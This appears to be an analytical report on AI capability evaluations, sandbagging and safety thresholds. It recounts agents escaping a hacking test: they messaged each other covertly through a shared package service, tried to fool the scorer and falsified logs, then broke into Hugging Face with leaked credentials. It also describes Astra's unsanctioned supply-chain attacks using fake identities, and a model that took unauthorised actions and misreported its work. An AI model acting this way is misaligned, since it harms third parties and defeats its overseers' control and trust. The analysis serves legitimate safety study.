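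Anthropic replaced both rules in October 2024. Its testers then had to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how larger models and new research would change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be.

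The sixfold buffer was probably too small to last. In March 2025 Anthropic estimated informally that improvements after training were worth a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, they would use up the buffer in about twenty months. Some techniques in the 2023 estimates would have exceeded it on their own.

Matching an adversary's elicitation effort is a better aim than using 1% of the model's training compute, since an attacker's budget doesn't depend on it. But an auditor could check the 1% rule by asking how much compute the testers had used. To check whether the testers matched the adversary, an auditor would first have to know what Anthropic thought the adversary could do.

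| Policy | Effort the tests should match | Methods named | Figure for money or computing | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A share of compute | – | 1% | Sixfold |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Potential adversaries | – | None | Informal estimates |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significant effort" | Capability evaluations, as an example | None | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The high end of what attackers are likely to do | Strongest settings, rare refusals, best available harness; further training if the weights will be public | None | No figure |
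| Google, April 2026 | Systems that people will probably build | "Appropriate" harness and computing time | None | Alert thresholds |

OpenAI's wording is stricter than Google's. A company that used an ordinary harness could argue that it was "appropriate", but not that it was the best available. OpenAI's framework still allows a decision based on less effort. Every model it covers goes through automated tests before release, and for each test OpenAI has set a result that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below these results, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached a threshold, and need not order a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The conclusion then depends on how well the automated tests draw out the model's abilities.

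Google uses alert thresholds to warn that a model is approaching a Critical level. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move these thresholds. It may also move a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable. That is reasonable if the original warning came too early, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without knowing the margin between the alert threshold and the Critical level before and after the move.

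### What a claim without a budget means

A claim that nobody can get a model to do X is false for almost any model if it sets no limit on effort. Someone with a large enough data centre could take a weak model, add more parameters and keep training it until it could do X, even if the original weights contributed almost nothing. There is no obvious point between writing a better prompt and this kind of retraining where drawing out an ability becomes teaching a new one, but a limit on effort can exclude the extreme cases.

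When a company doesn't state a budget, readers have to guess whose budget it means. If it means the testers' budget, the claim is easy to support but doesn't cover a user who spends more. OpenAI's wording suggests it means the budget of the adversary in its threat model. But its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks don't specify how much money or time the adversary has, so readers can't check whether the testers spent enough.

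Suppose two companies test the same model against the same threshold, an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. One allows 2.5 million tokens per task, finds that the model reaches 80% only on tasks of up to two hours, and concludes that it is below the threshold. The other allows 50 million tokens, finds that the limit is 14 hours, and concludes that the model is above the threshold. Both could have tested competently, and they would disagree only because neither the threshold nor the claim specified a token budget.

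A budget also has to include help from other people. A novice with $1,000 can't develop a harness like Naptime's, but can download one if an expert publishes it. Testers who want to know what a novice could do therefore have to use the best public tools, however much skill it took to make them.

A complete claim might be that an attacker who spends less than $1,000 on a target, using harnesses that are public in October 2026 and without training the model further, has at most a 5% chance of breaking in. Critics could then dispute the $1,000 limit or test the 5% figure themselves. McFadyen and colleagues recommend going further and publishing results across a range of budgets. Results at high budgets indicate what a well-funded group could do, and those at low budgets indicate how easily everyone else could do it.

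### Models that underperform in tests

Elicitation can fall short because testers have limited time, money and ideas, or because the model does worse in a test than it would in use. Researchers call this *sandbagging* when the model does it deliberately. A model might sandbag because training has given it a goal that a low score would serve. It may also do worse without aiming for a low score, because it has learned to behave differently in situations that look like tests.

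Evidence suggests that models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The best model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. A model that can recognise tests could underperform only in tests, though it won't necessarily do so. Anthropic warns that AI systems "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

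Detecting underperformance is difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and had a second team try to identify which ones did. The second team couldn't reliably tell them apart from the others. Studying the models' answers didn't work when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Examining their internal workings seemed more promising at first but also produced false alarms.

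Further training consistently restored the underperforming models to their full ability, even when the team had only one correct example of the task. Better prompts were much less reliable. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Training still helps a developer claiming that a model can't do a task, because that claim depends on the highest score the model can reach, whatever the reason for an earlier low score.

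The models in the game underperformed because people had trained them to, so the remedy might not work as well on a model that developed the tendency by itself. The remedy is also limited because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, testers need examples of success to train the model on. They can collect examples of known software flaws, but not of an attack that no human has thought of.

OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research topic. Its framework suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or using a cautious upper estimate of how the model would have scored without it. That estimate requires evidence from outside the suspect test, such as the model's results on ordinary tasks where it has no reason to do badly. OpenAI's separate governance framework describes a top tier of risk, which it calls exploratory, in which monitoring a model and its written reasoning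 can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. In that tier, a low score would be almost worthless as evidence that the model lacks a capability.

### Can tests ever give an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can't rule out a capability just by observing what a model does, because there is no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out all of its ability. Further training, a new harness or an unexpected way of using the model could draw out abilities that the testers missed. Models can also learn from material that a user gives them during a task, so a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous project might succeed once it has the right documents. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a model's failure to show a capability in a test is not, by itself, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

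One reply is that a threshold concerning novices only requires showing that novices can't get the model to do X with the resources they have, not setting an upper bound on everything the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart partly accept this. They think tests could in principle rule out misuse if testers were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they doubt that current tests meet this standard. Testers can meet it much more easily for amateurs than for a state with a secret weapons programme, because they don't know what such a state can do. The reply fails for sabotage by the model itself, since a model acting on its own might use abilities that no human managed to draw out.

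If a model's results stop improving as its budget grows, that is some evidence that larger budgets won't help. AISI is trying to identify "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a model stops solving harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues warn that results can also level off because the test limits the number of steps or handles long tasks badly. Even if GPT-4 Turbo's results had levelled off at 5% with its first harness, that would have revealed nothing about what it could do with Naptime's. A model that is deliberately underperforming could also produce a flat curve. A flat curve is therefore good evidence about the method tested, provided the model is doing its best.

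Failure after further training is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure with prompts alone, because training can overcome many obstacles that prompts can't. If testers train a model on good examples of a task and it still fails, a user who has only prompts will probably fail too. The evidence is weaker for abilities that testers have no examples of, and for users who can do much more training than the testers did.

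The developer can also leave a safety margin for whatever its testers missed. If a model solves 2% of the tasks and the threshold is 60%, the elicitation gap would have to be at least 58 points for the model to reach the threshold. Naptime's harness alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's result by 66 points, so gaps that large do occur. A developer can reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion by using strong methods from the start and basing the margin on how much similar results have improved in the past.

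Barnett and Thiergart are right that none of this amounts to proof. But if a developer has trained the model further, tried several harnesses and seen the results level off far below the threshold, it has good grounds for claiming that attackers with a particular budget won't reach the threshold in the next few months. Its grounds are much weaker if the results are still rising when the testing budget runs out.

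### After the weights are public

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can control some of the effort users put into elicitation. It can refuse to let them train the model further, and it can test again when a better harness appears and add safeguards if necessary. Its testers also have an advantage over attackers because they can use a version that rarely refuses and train it on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if the weights become public or someone steals them. An inability claim that relies on this advantage therefore depends partly on the company's security.

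A claim limited to a stated budget and date can remain true, but once the weights are public, people can keep using the model long after that date. The same money will also buy more tokens. If the price of a token halves every year, $1,000 will pay for eight times as many after three years. In AISI's example, those three doublings would raise the success rate from 30% to about 46% without any new methods.

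When a model's weights are public, a flat curve of results against elicitation effort is much less reassuring, because users can train the model further and get a different curve. Tests that included further training are still useful because they cover what these users will do, but they only cover users who spend about as much as the testers did.

A safety margin also remains after the weights are released, but when it runs out, the company can't add safeguards to the copies people have already downloaded. The margin has to be large enough from the start. At Anthropic's informal estimate of a factor of 3 a year, a margin meant to last five years would have to be 3⁵, or about 240-fold, instead of sixfold. Anthropic estimated total progress, including larger training runs and better algorithms, at about 35-fold a year, so a developer releasing the weights would need a model about a year and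 a half of frontier progress below the threshold.

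## What does an inability claim leave open about how a model behaves?

An inability claim covers only what a model cannot do. Suppose a company correctly claims that neither of two models can design a pathogen or break into a hardened network. The company asks each model to repair a program, and there is one test that neither can get to pass. One model reports the failure, while the other rewrites the test so that it passes and then reports success. The inability claim is true of both models, and a framework based on capability thresholds would treat them alike. Models can also differ in whether they respect limits, such as an instruction to leave a certain server alone, and in how they act under pressure, such as when a task turns out to be impossible.

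Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that a real inability to do X protects against misuse, accidents and the model's own bad goals at once, and that no claim about behaviour offers as much protection. A model that behaves perfectly for a company's customers may behave differently after a thief steals its weights and trains them on criminal tasks. The thresholds also concern harms that could kill thousands of people, which are far more serious than a doctored software test.

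The reply is right about X itself. But an inability to do X doesn't protect against lesser harms, which can still be serious. The reply also assumes that a company can establish the inability without relying on the model's behaviour, but capability tests only work if the model takes them as the testers intended. Both problems appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face.

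### The Hugging Face incident

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a specified flaw in a program into a working attack and submit a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work in order to measure the models' full ability. Each agent (a running copy of a model) had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment without direct internet access. The agents shared one service, Artifactory, which supplied software packages.

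Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning.

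On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents were using the same service. It put a request for help in a folder's name. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way. About 1,200 eventually did so, sending over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another.

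The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so hundreds of them tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer never checked the transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

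The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues about the scorer there. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's server reveal its files, and later another ran commands on the server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out those that were still running, about 700 agents had taken part. They had run code on 41 of the workers that process the company's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, OpenAI connected its models with it.

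The transcripts indicate that many of the models saw this as cheating, although an early report by Fortune (2026) suggested that they may not have. Wijk and colleagues found agents that noted the user had authorised only the target server and then carried on. One agent's stated reasons were that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same. Of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer or its source code, and 21 in helping the other agents.

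Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and their judgments about what was acceptable were sometimes odd. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access, but another vetoed the email as social engineering. The second agent had the same name as the one that had built the malicious dataset. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

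Wijk and colleagues had six days for this work and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What the rating had promised

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had rated Sol High for cybersecurity, but not Critical.

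"Not Critical" is an inability claim with two parts. Sol must be unable to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, and it must also be unable to devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Sol's actions at Hugging Face probably don't contradict this. One Sol agent confirmed that some leaked credentials worked and used them to create a repository. Another ran code on a worker by reproducing an attack that the research model had developed, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get much further. A third used a stolen credential to copy some rows from a private dataset.

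The research model is a harder case. OpenAI concluded from the incident that autonomous agents can work together and "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the second part of the Critical definition. Someone defending a lower rating could answer that hundreds of agents worked together and that they started with leaked passwords. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have, even with a very long time. An inability claim therefore has to specify whether "the model" means one copy or seven hundred, because a test that runs each copy separately provides evidence only about a single copy.

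Whatever the right rating for the research model, Sol's "not Critical" rating could be correct and the incident could still happen. The rating did not imply that Sol would stay inside its sandbox, leave other people's passwords alone or tell anyone what was going on. Using a leaked password takes very little skill, and the break-in fell far short of the severe harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

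Ratings also depend on tests like ExploitGym, which the agents were trying to cheat. If they had submitted the flags they had calculated, OpenAI might have credited them with attacks they never carried out. Overestimating their ability would have been the safer error. But a model willing to cheat for a high score might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and OpenAI would then be relying on the model's honesty to show that it lacks the ability.

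To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off production safeguards that would have flagged the attack, according to its own later analysis. During the test, it relied on the sandbox, its security monitoring and the models' inclination to stay in the sandbox. The monitoring had raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run on 27 June, and staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

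### How the situation changes behaviour

Testers can sum up a capability by the best result they get. A model's propensity to overstep limits has no single value of this kind, because it depends on what the model is doing and under what conditions. The overall rate is an average across situations:

Pr(violation) = Σ Pr(situation) × Pr(violation in that situation)

How often a model behaves a certain way depends on what people use it for. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI let them work longer.

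A model's behavior also depends on its instructions and harness. After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the harness and instructions that OpenAI's customers get. This is reassuring for people who use those products unmodified, but less so for a company that builds its own harness, because nobody has measured the rate there.

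Such behaviour isn't confined to hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the Google Drive links it needed because it had no internet access. It tried to break into Artifactory to get access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. When the company reviewed its training records, it found that models had sometimes earned a reward for using methods like this, and that probing of off-limits infrastructure became more common during part of the training of the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face. A threshold for cyberattacks would not have prompted anyone to look for this behaviour in spreadsheet work.

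### Opposite results for Astra

Astra, which OpenAI released in September with a Critical rating, is better at hacking than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately including a way to break in. Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, while Sol failed every time.

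In OpenAI's decoy test, Astra was also the better behaved of the two. It left the decoys alone, while Sol tried to access them in 56% of runs. (The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, a report on Astra's launch, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test.)

On 28 September AISI published the opposite result in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that the target uses. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs without being asked to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, while GPT-5.5, an older model, never did.

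Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. Astra then proposed attacking third-party software outside the scope of the test. It wrote the harmful code and invented identities to submit it under. To win the simulated reviewer's trust, it first submitted harmless contributions and posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. The reviewer accepted the harmful code.

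| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The hardest ExploitGym tasks | A security task, with a summary of failed attempts |
| Forbidden act | Going after decoys in the surrounding infrastructure | Attacking software outside the test's scope |
| What the figure counts | Attempts | Completed attacks |
| Cyber safeguards | Observing but not blocking | Classifiers off |
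| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Both results can be correct, because the tests measured different things. OpenAI counted attempts, whereas AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. Suppose that Sol and Astra each tried in half of AISI's runs, and that Astra succeeded in 58% of its attempts and Sol in 13%. This difference in skill alone would produce roughly the figures AISI found. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models. But a company that knows only how often a model completes an attack can't tell how often a more capable model with the same inclinations would complete one.

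The tests also differed in how clearly they marked the limits. OpenAI had concentrated on training Astra to respect explicit restrictions, and in another of its tests, Astra never tried to get around a reviewing model's refusal to allow an action. In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions so that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

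Limits are hard to write down completely. OpenAI describes an earlier AISI test in which the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI also gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond what it had intended. Two involved Sol, and the others involved models from another company. No list of forbidden systems can name everything on the internet, so the model has to infer part of the limit from what the testers probably want.

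OpenAI's test was also closer to a known failure, the Hugging Face incident, which the company had drawn on in preparing Astra. A model can stop making a known mistake and still make a similar one in a new setting. AISI thinks past incidents are a valuable guide to what to test, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures no earlier model has shown. It calls this an open technical question.

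If Astra recognised that it was being tested, it may have behaved better than usual in OpenAI's test, or worse than usual in AISI's because no real system was at risk. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results, but thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Evidence from more ordinary work suggests that Astra behaves better than Sol, with exceptions. OpenAI's system card, the safety report it published with the model, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's rate is about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so a company that gave it 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about six of these flags daily. In one case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used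 it to read Slack messages. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

AISI tested whether Anthropic's models undermine safety research. It found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, while Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. AISI warns that it tested only a limited number of scenarios, so a good result doesn't show that a model will never undermine such work.

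### Documents that specify behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA reports that faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. A model should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, instead of just following instructions literally. Anthropic's document is a "constitution" of principles that guides the behaviour of its Claude models.

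The Model Spec's values apply easily to the Hugging Face agents. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its models could exploit particular flaws, so an agent that faked the result was not faithful to that intention. Agents also developed a way to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run, and Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small trials of the method, but the method was meant to deceive the scorer, which is plainly dishonest. Neither fault affects whether a model is above a capability threshold.

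Reaching a threshold also triggers stronger safeguards, whereas departing from the Model Spec has no such fixed consequence. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, and it did not withdraw them. The behaviour described in the Model Spec plays no part in the claim that a model is below a threshold, but it has become part of the case for releasing a Critical model. For Astra, OpenAI wanted protection both from malicious users and from unauthorised actions by the model itself. It relies first on the model's alignment (how far it acts as people intend) and then on monitoring to guard against the model's unauthorised actions.

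These documents are attempts at a positive specification, a checkable statement of what a system must do or be like. Checking is difficult, partly because the values can conflict. Suppose a user wants a report finished tonight, and the model finds a colleague's password that would unlock the missing figures. One assessor might conclude that using it serves the user's intent, since the colleague would surely agree, while another might conclude that it breaches the colleague's right to decide. The word "care" is at least as open to interpretation as "significantly help" is in a capability threshold.

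Testers also can't learn much by asking a model about the rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could state that the attack was outside their task, but they went ahead anyway. The reasoning that models write down as they work is better evidence, and Wijk and colleagues learned most of what they know about motives from it. This evidence may become less useful, though. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

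Another approach is to look for the causes of misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the developer's remedy would address those causes. If OpenAI can show that its training rewarded models for attacking Artifactory and that it has removed the reward, this is evidence about many untested situations, though incomplete, because other parts of training may have taught the same habit. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover these causes or whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse.

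### A release that alignment tests stopped

On 28 September, the day AISI published its results on Astra, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor planned for October. The model had overstepped its authority in internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission or used external tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

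A capability threshold would probably not have stopped this release. GPT-6 Astra already had a Critical rating for cybersecurity and was on sale, so OpenAI could presumably have released a similarly capable successor with the same safeguards. The company held the successor back because of how it behaved.

The case also shows that capability and behaviour aren't independent in training, though they can vary separately. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI had trained for persistence in the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. A persistent model is more useful on long tasks, but it also has more chances to try something it shouldn't.

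OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that this model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign of losing ground, because he expects alignment to become harder and the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

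OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model's reporting was inaccurate. GPT-6.2 Astra's lapses may well be milder. But neither news report gave a figure for Jain's "bar", and an outsider who has only her description can't tell whether the new model met the bar or OpenAI lowered it.

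## What happens when a developer can no longer say that the model is unable?

OpenAI had already stopped claiming that its best models were unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, so it judged GPT-6.1 Astra on its behaviour. Since May 2025, developers have given up such claims in one domain after another. They usually did so before anyone had shown that a model had the dangerous ability, because they could no longer rule it out.

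### Who has to prove what

Tests can show that a model is below a threshold, show that it is above, or be inconclusive. When they are inconclusive, whether the model gets safeguards depends on the burden of proof. A company that applies safeguards only to models it has shown to be above the threshold will release this model without them. A stricter rule requires safeguards for every model the company hasn't shown to be below the threshold. A company that announces a "cannot rule out" finding is following the stricter rule. The finding means that the evidence is inconclusive, and the model may turn out to be harmless.

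The stricter rule makes sense because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that safeguards cost c, that they would prevent an expected loss L if the model is above the threshold, and that the probability of its being above is p. The safeguards are worth having when

p × L > c

When thousands of lives are at stake, a company doesn't need to believe that its model is probably dangerous to justify safeguards. If the loss they would prevent is a thousand times their cost, safeguards are worth having whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.1%.

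Taken literally, though, the rule would cover every capable model, since no amount of testing can completely exclude a capability. A company therefore has to decide how likely it must be that a model has the capability before the rule applies. If a 1% chance were enough, almost any frontier model might need the safeguards, while a 40% cutoff would barely differ from waiting for proof. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a figure, so outsiders can't tell from a "cannot rule out" finding how close to the threshold the company thinks the model is.

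### Biology first, then cybersecurity

| Date | Model | Threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Cannot rule out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI High: biological and chemical weapons | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI High: cyberattack | Treated as High, as a precaution |
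| 7 August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI Critical: cyberattack | Cannot rule out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI Critical: cyberattack | Reached |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic: known weapons; novel weapons | Reached the first, not the second |
| 10 November 2026 | No current model | Anthropic: automated AI research | Met, on expected progress |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It had not established that the model could do this, but it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, including classifiers, as a precaution. Anthropic later concluded that it had been able to implement them at a reasonable cost.

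OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and described the safeguards and tests it would add. In July it applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It did so without definitive evidence that the product could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon.

Precaution in biology causes relatively little inconvenience overall because most customers never ask about pathogens, but it does burden biologists. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that biologists joke about how restrictive the company's classifiers are, and that competitors use this to win customers.

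In cybersecurity, precaution affects many more people, because attacking a program takes largely the same skills as repairing it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this domain in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had built for programming.

Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks, but it still held back a model because of the risk of them. According to Amodei, the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and offered them only to selected partners, for defensive work, until it had stronger cyber safeguards in June. He thinks Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. So a company can respond to a dangerous ability without a written threshold for it, but outsiders then have no published promise to hold it to.

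In June, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as the one for general use, with additional safeguards in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Any claim about what the underlying model is unable to do applies equally to both. If the model can break into a network, it can do so in either configuration, and only the safeguards stop Fable 5's users from using that capability. Anthropic nevertheless describes these safeguards as blocking the model's "ability" to perform such tasks.

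By September, Anthropic was no longer relying on uncertainty about whether a model had reached its lower weapons threshold. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached that threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher one, which covers novel weapons. The case for releasing the model therefore depended on safeguards for known weapons and on the claim that the model lacked the specified capability for novel ones. If that claim is wrong, safeguards designed to stop amateurs may not stop the well-funded teams that the higher threshold concerns.

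### Astra and the Critical level

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day, while it was still testing. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can alert security staff, who review the activity and interrupt it if necessary.

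Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level by meeting either of two conditions, one on zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that a product's makers don't yet know about) and the other on whole attack operations. The table compares the definition's wording with the evidence OpenAI published.

| Wording | Published evidence | What remains open |
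|---|---|---|
| Develops "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system, using flaws Astra had found | Little |
| "Of all severity levels" | Attacks that ended in commands on the host computer and in full administrator rights | No breakdown by severity |
| In "many hardened real-world critical systems" | One browser, one operating system and a browser component | Whether this is "many", and whether the systems are "critical" |
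| "Without human intervention" | OpenAI's statement that nobody has to guide each step | What the experts who led the assessments did |
| Or: carries out "end-to-end novel strategies", given only a general goal | An attack that runs from opening a web page to commands on the computer | No complete operation against an organisation |

OpenAI also ran two benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model has to write attacks for flaws that are already public. That score is weak evidence, because the model might have seen the flaws or the attacks during training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 more recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. During this test it also discovered two unknown flaws and used them in an attack.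 These discoveries are better evidence of its skill than either score, since the model can't have memorised flaws that nobody had published.

The attack on the operating system started from an ordinary user's account and ended with full control of the machine. On its own, it is useful only to someone who already has access. An attacker could get that access through a browser, but OpenAI didn't report that Astra had combined its two attacks.

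The phrase "without human intervention" has the least published support. OpenAI says in its own summary that Astra works "without a person guiding each step", and Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, used the same words to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. That is a weaker claim, because an expert who chooses the target, sets up the tools and tells the model when it has gone wrong has intervened without guiding each step.

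A strict reader could therefore argue that OpenAI hadn't quite shown Astra to be Critical. But the question under the precautionary rule was whether Astra could be shown to be below the threshold, and this evidence couldn't plausibly show that. AISI's later tests, in which Astra repeatedly took over a simulated company network, also support the condition about whole operations, at least in simulation.

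### The case for releasing a Critical model

OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. OpenAI's framework had not defined the safeguards for this level, so the company first had to decide what they should be. It set two requirements for models with Astra's cyber abilities. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing zero-day exploits or carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful, unauthorised actions by the model, inside or outside the company. In effect, OpenAI was requiring a safety case with two main claims, neither of which is that the model lacks the ability.

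OpenAI kept its usual refusals, classifiers and monitoring, and also made Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts the company considered risky. A small group of testers got the most advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI cited the behavioural tests in which Astra had left decoys alone as evidence that the model would stay within its authority.

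The monitoring also affected people doing legitimate work. OpenAI warned that the monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users can review and approve a flagged action, but customers who use Astra through their own software can't, so their task stops.

As evidence for the safeguards, OpenAI cited retrospective tests suggesting that the safeguards already used in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This evidence is useful but limited, because OpenAI knew what that attack looked like when it ran the tests, and a new attack might look different. OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

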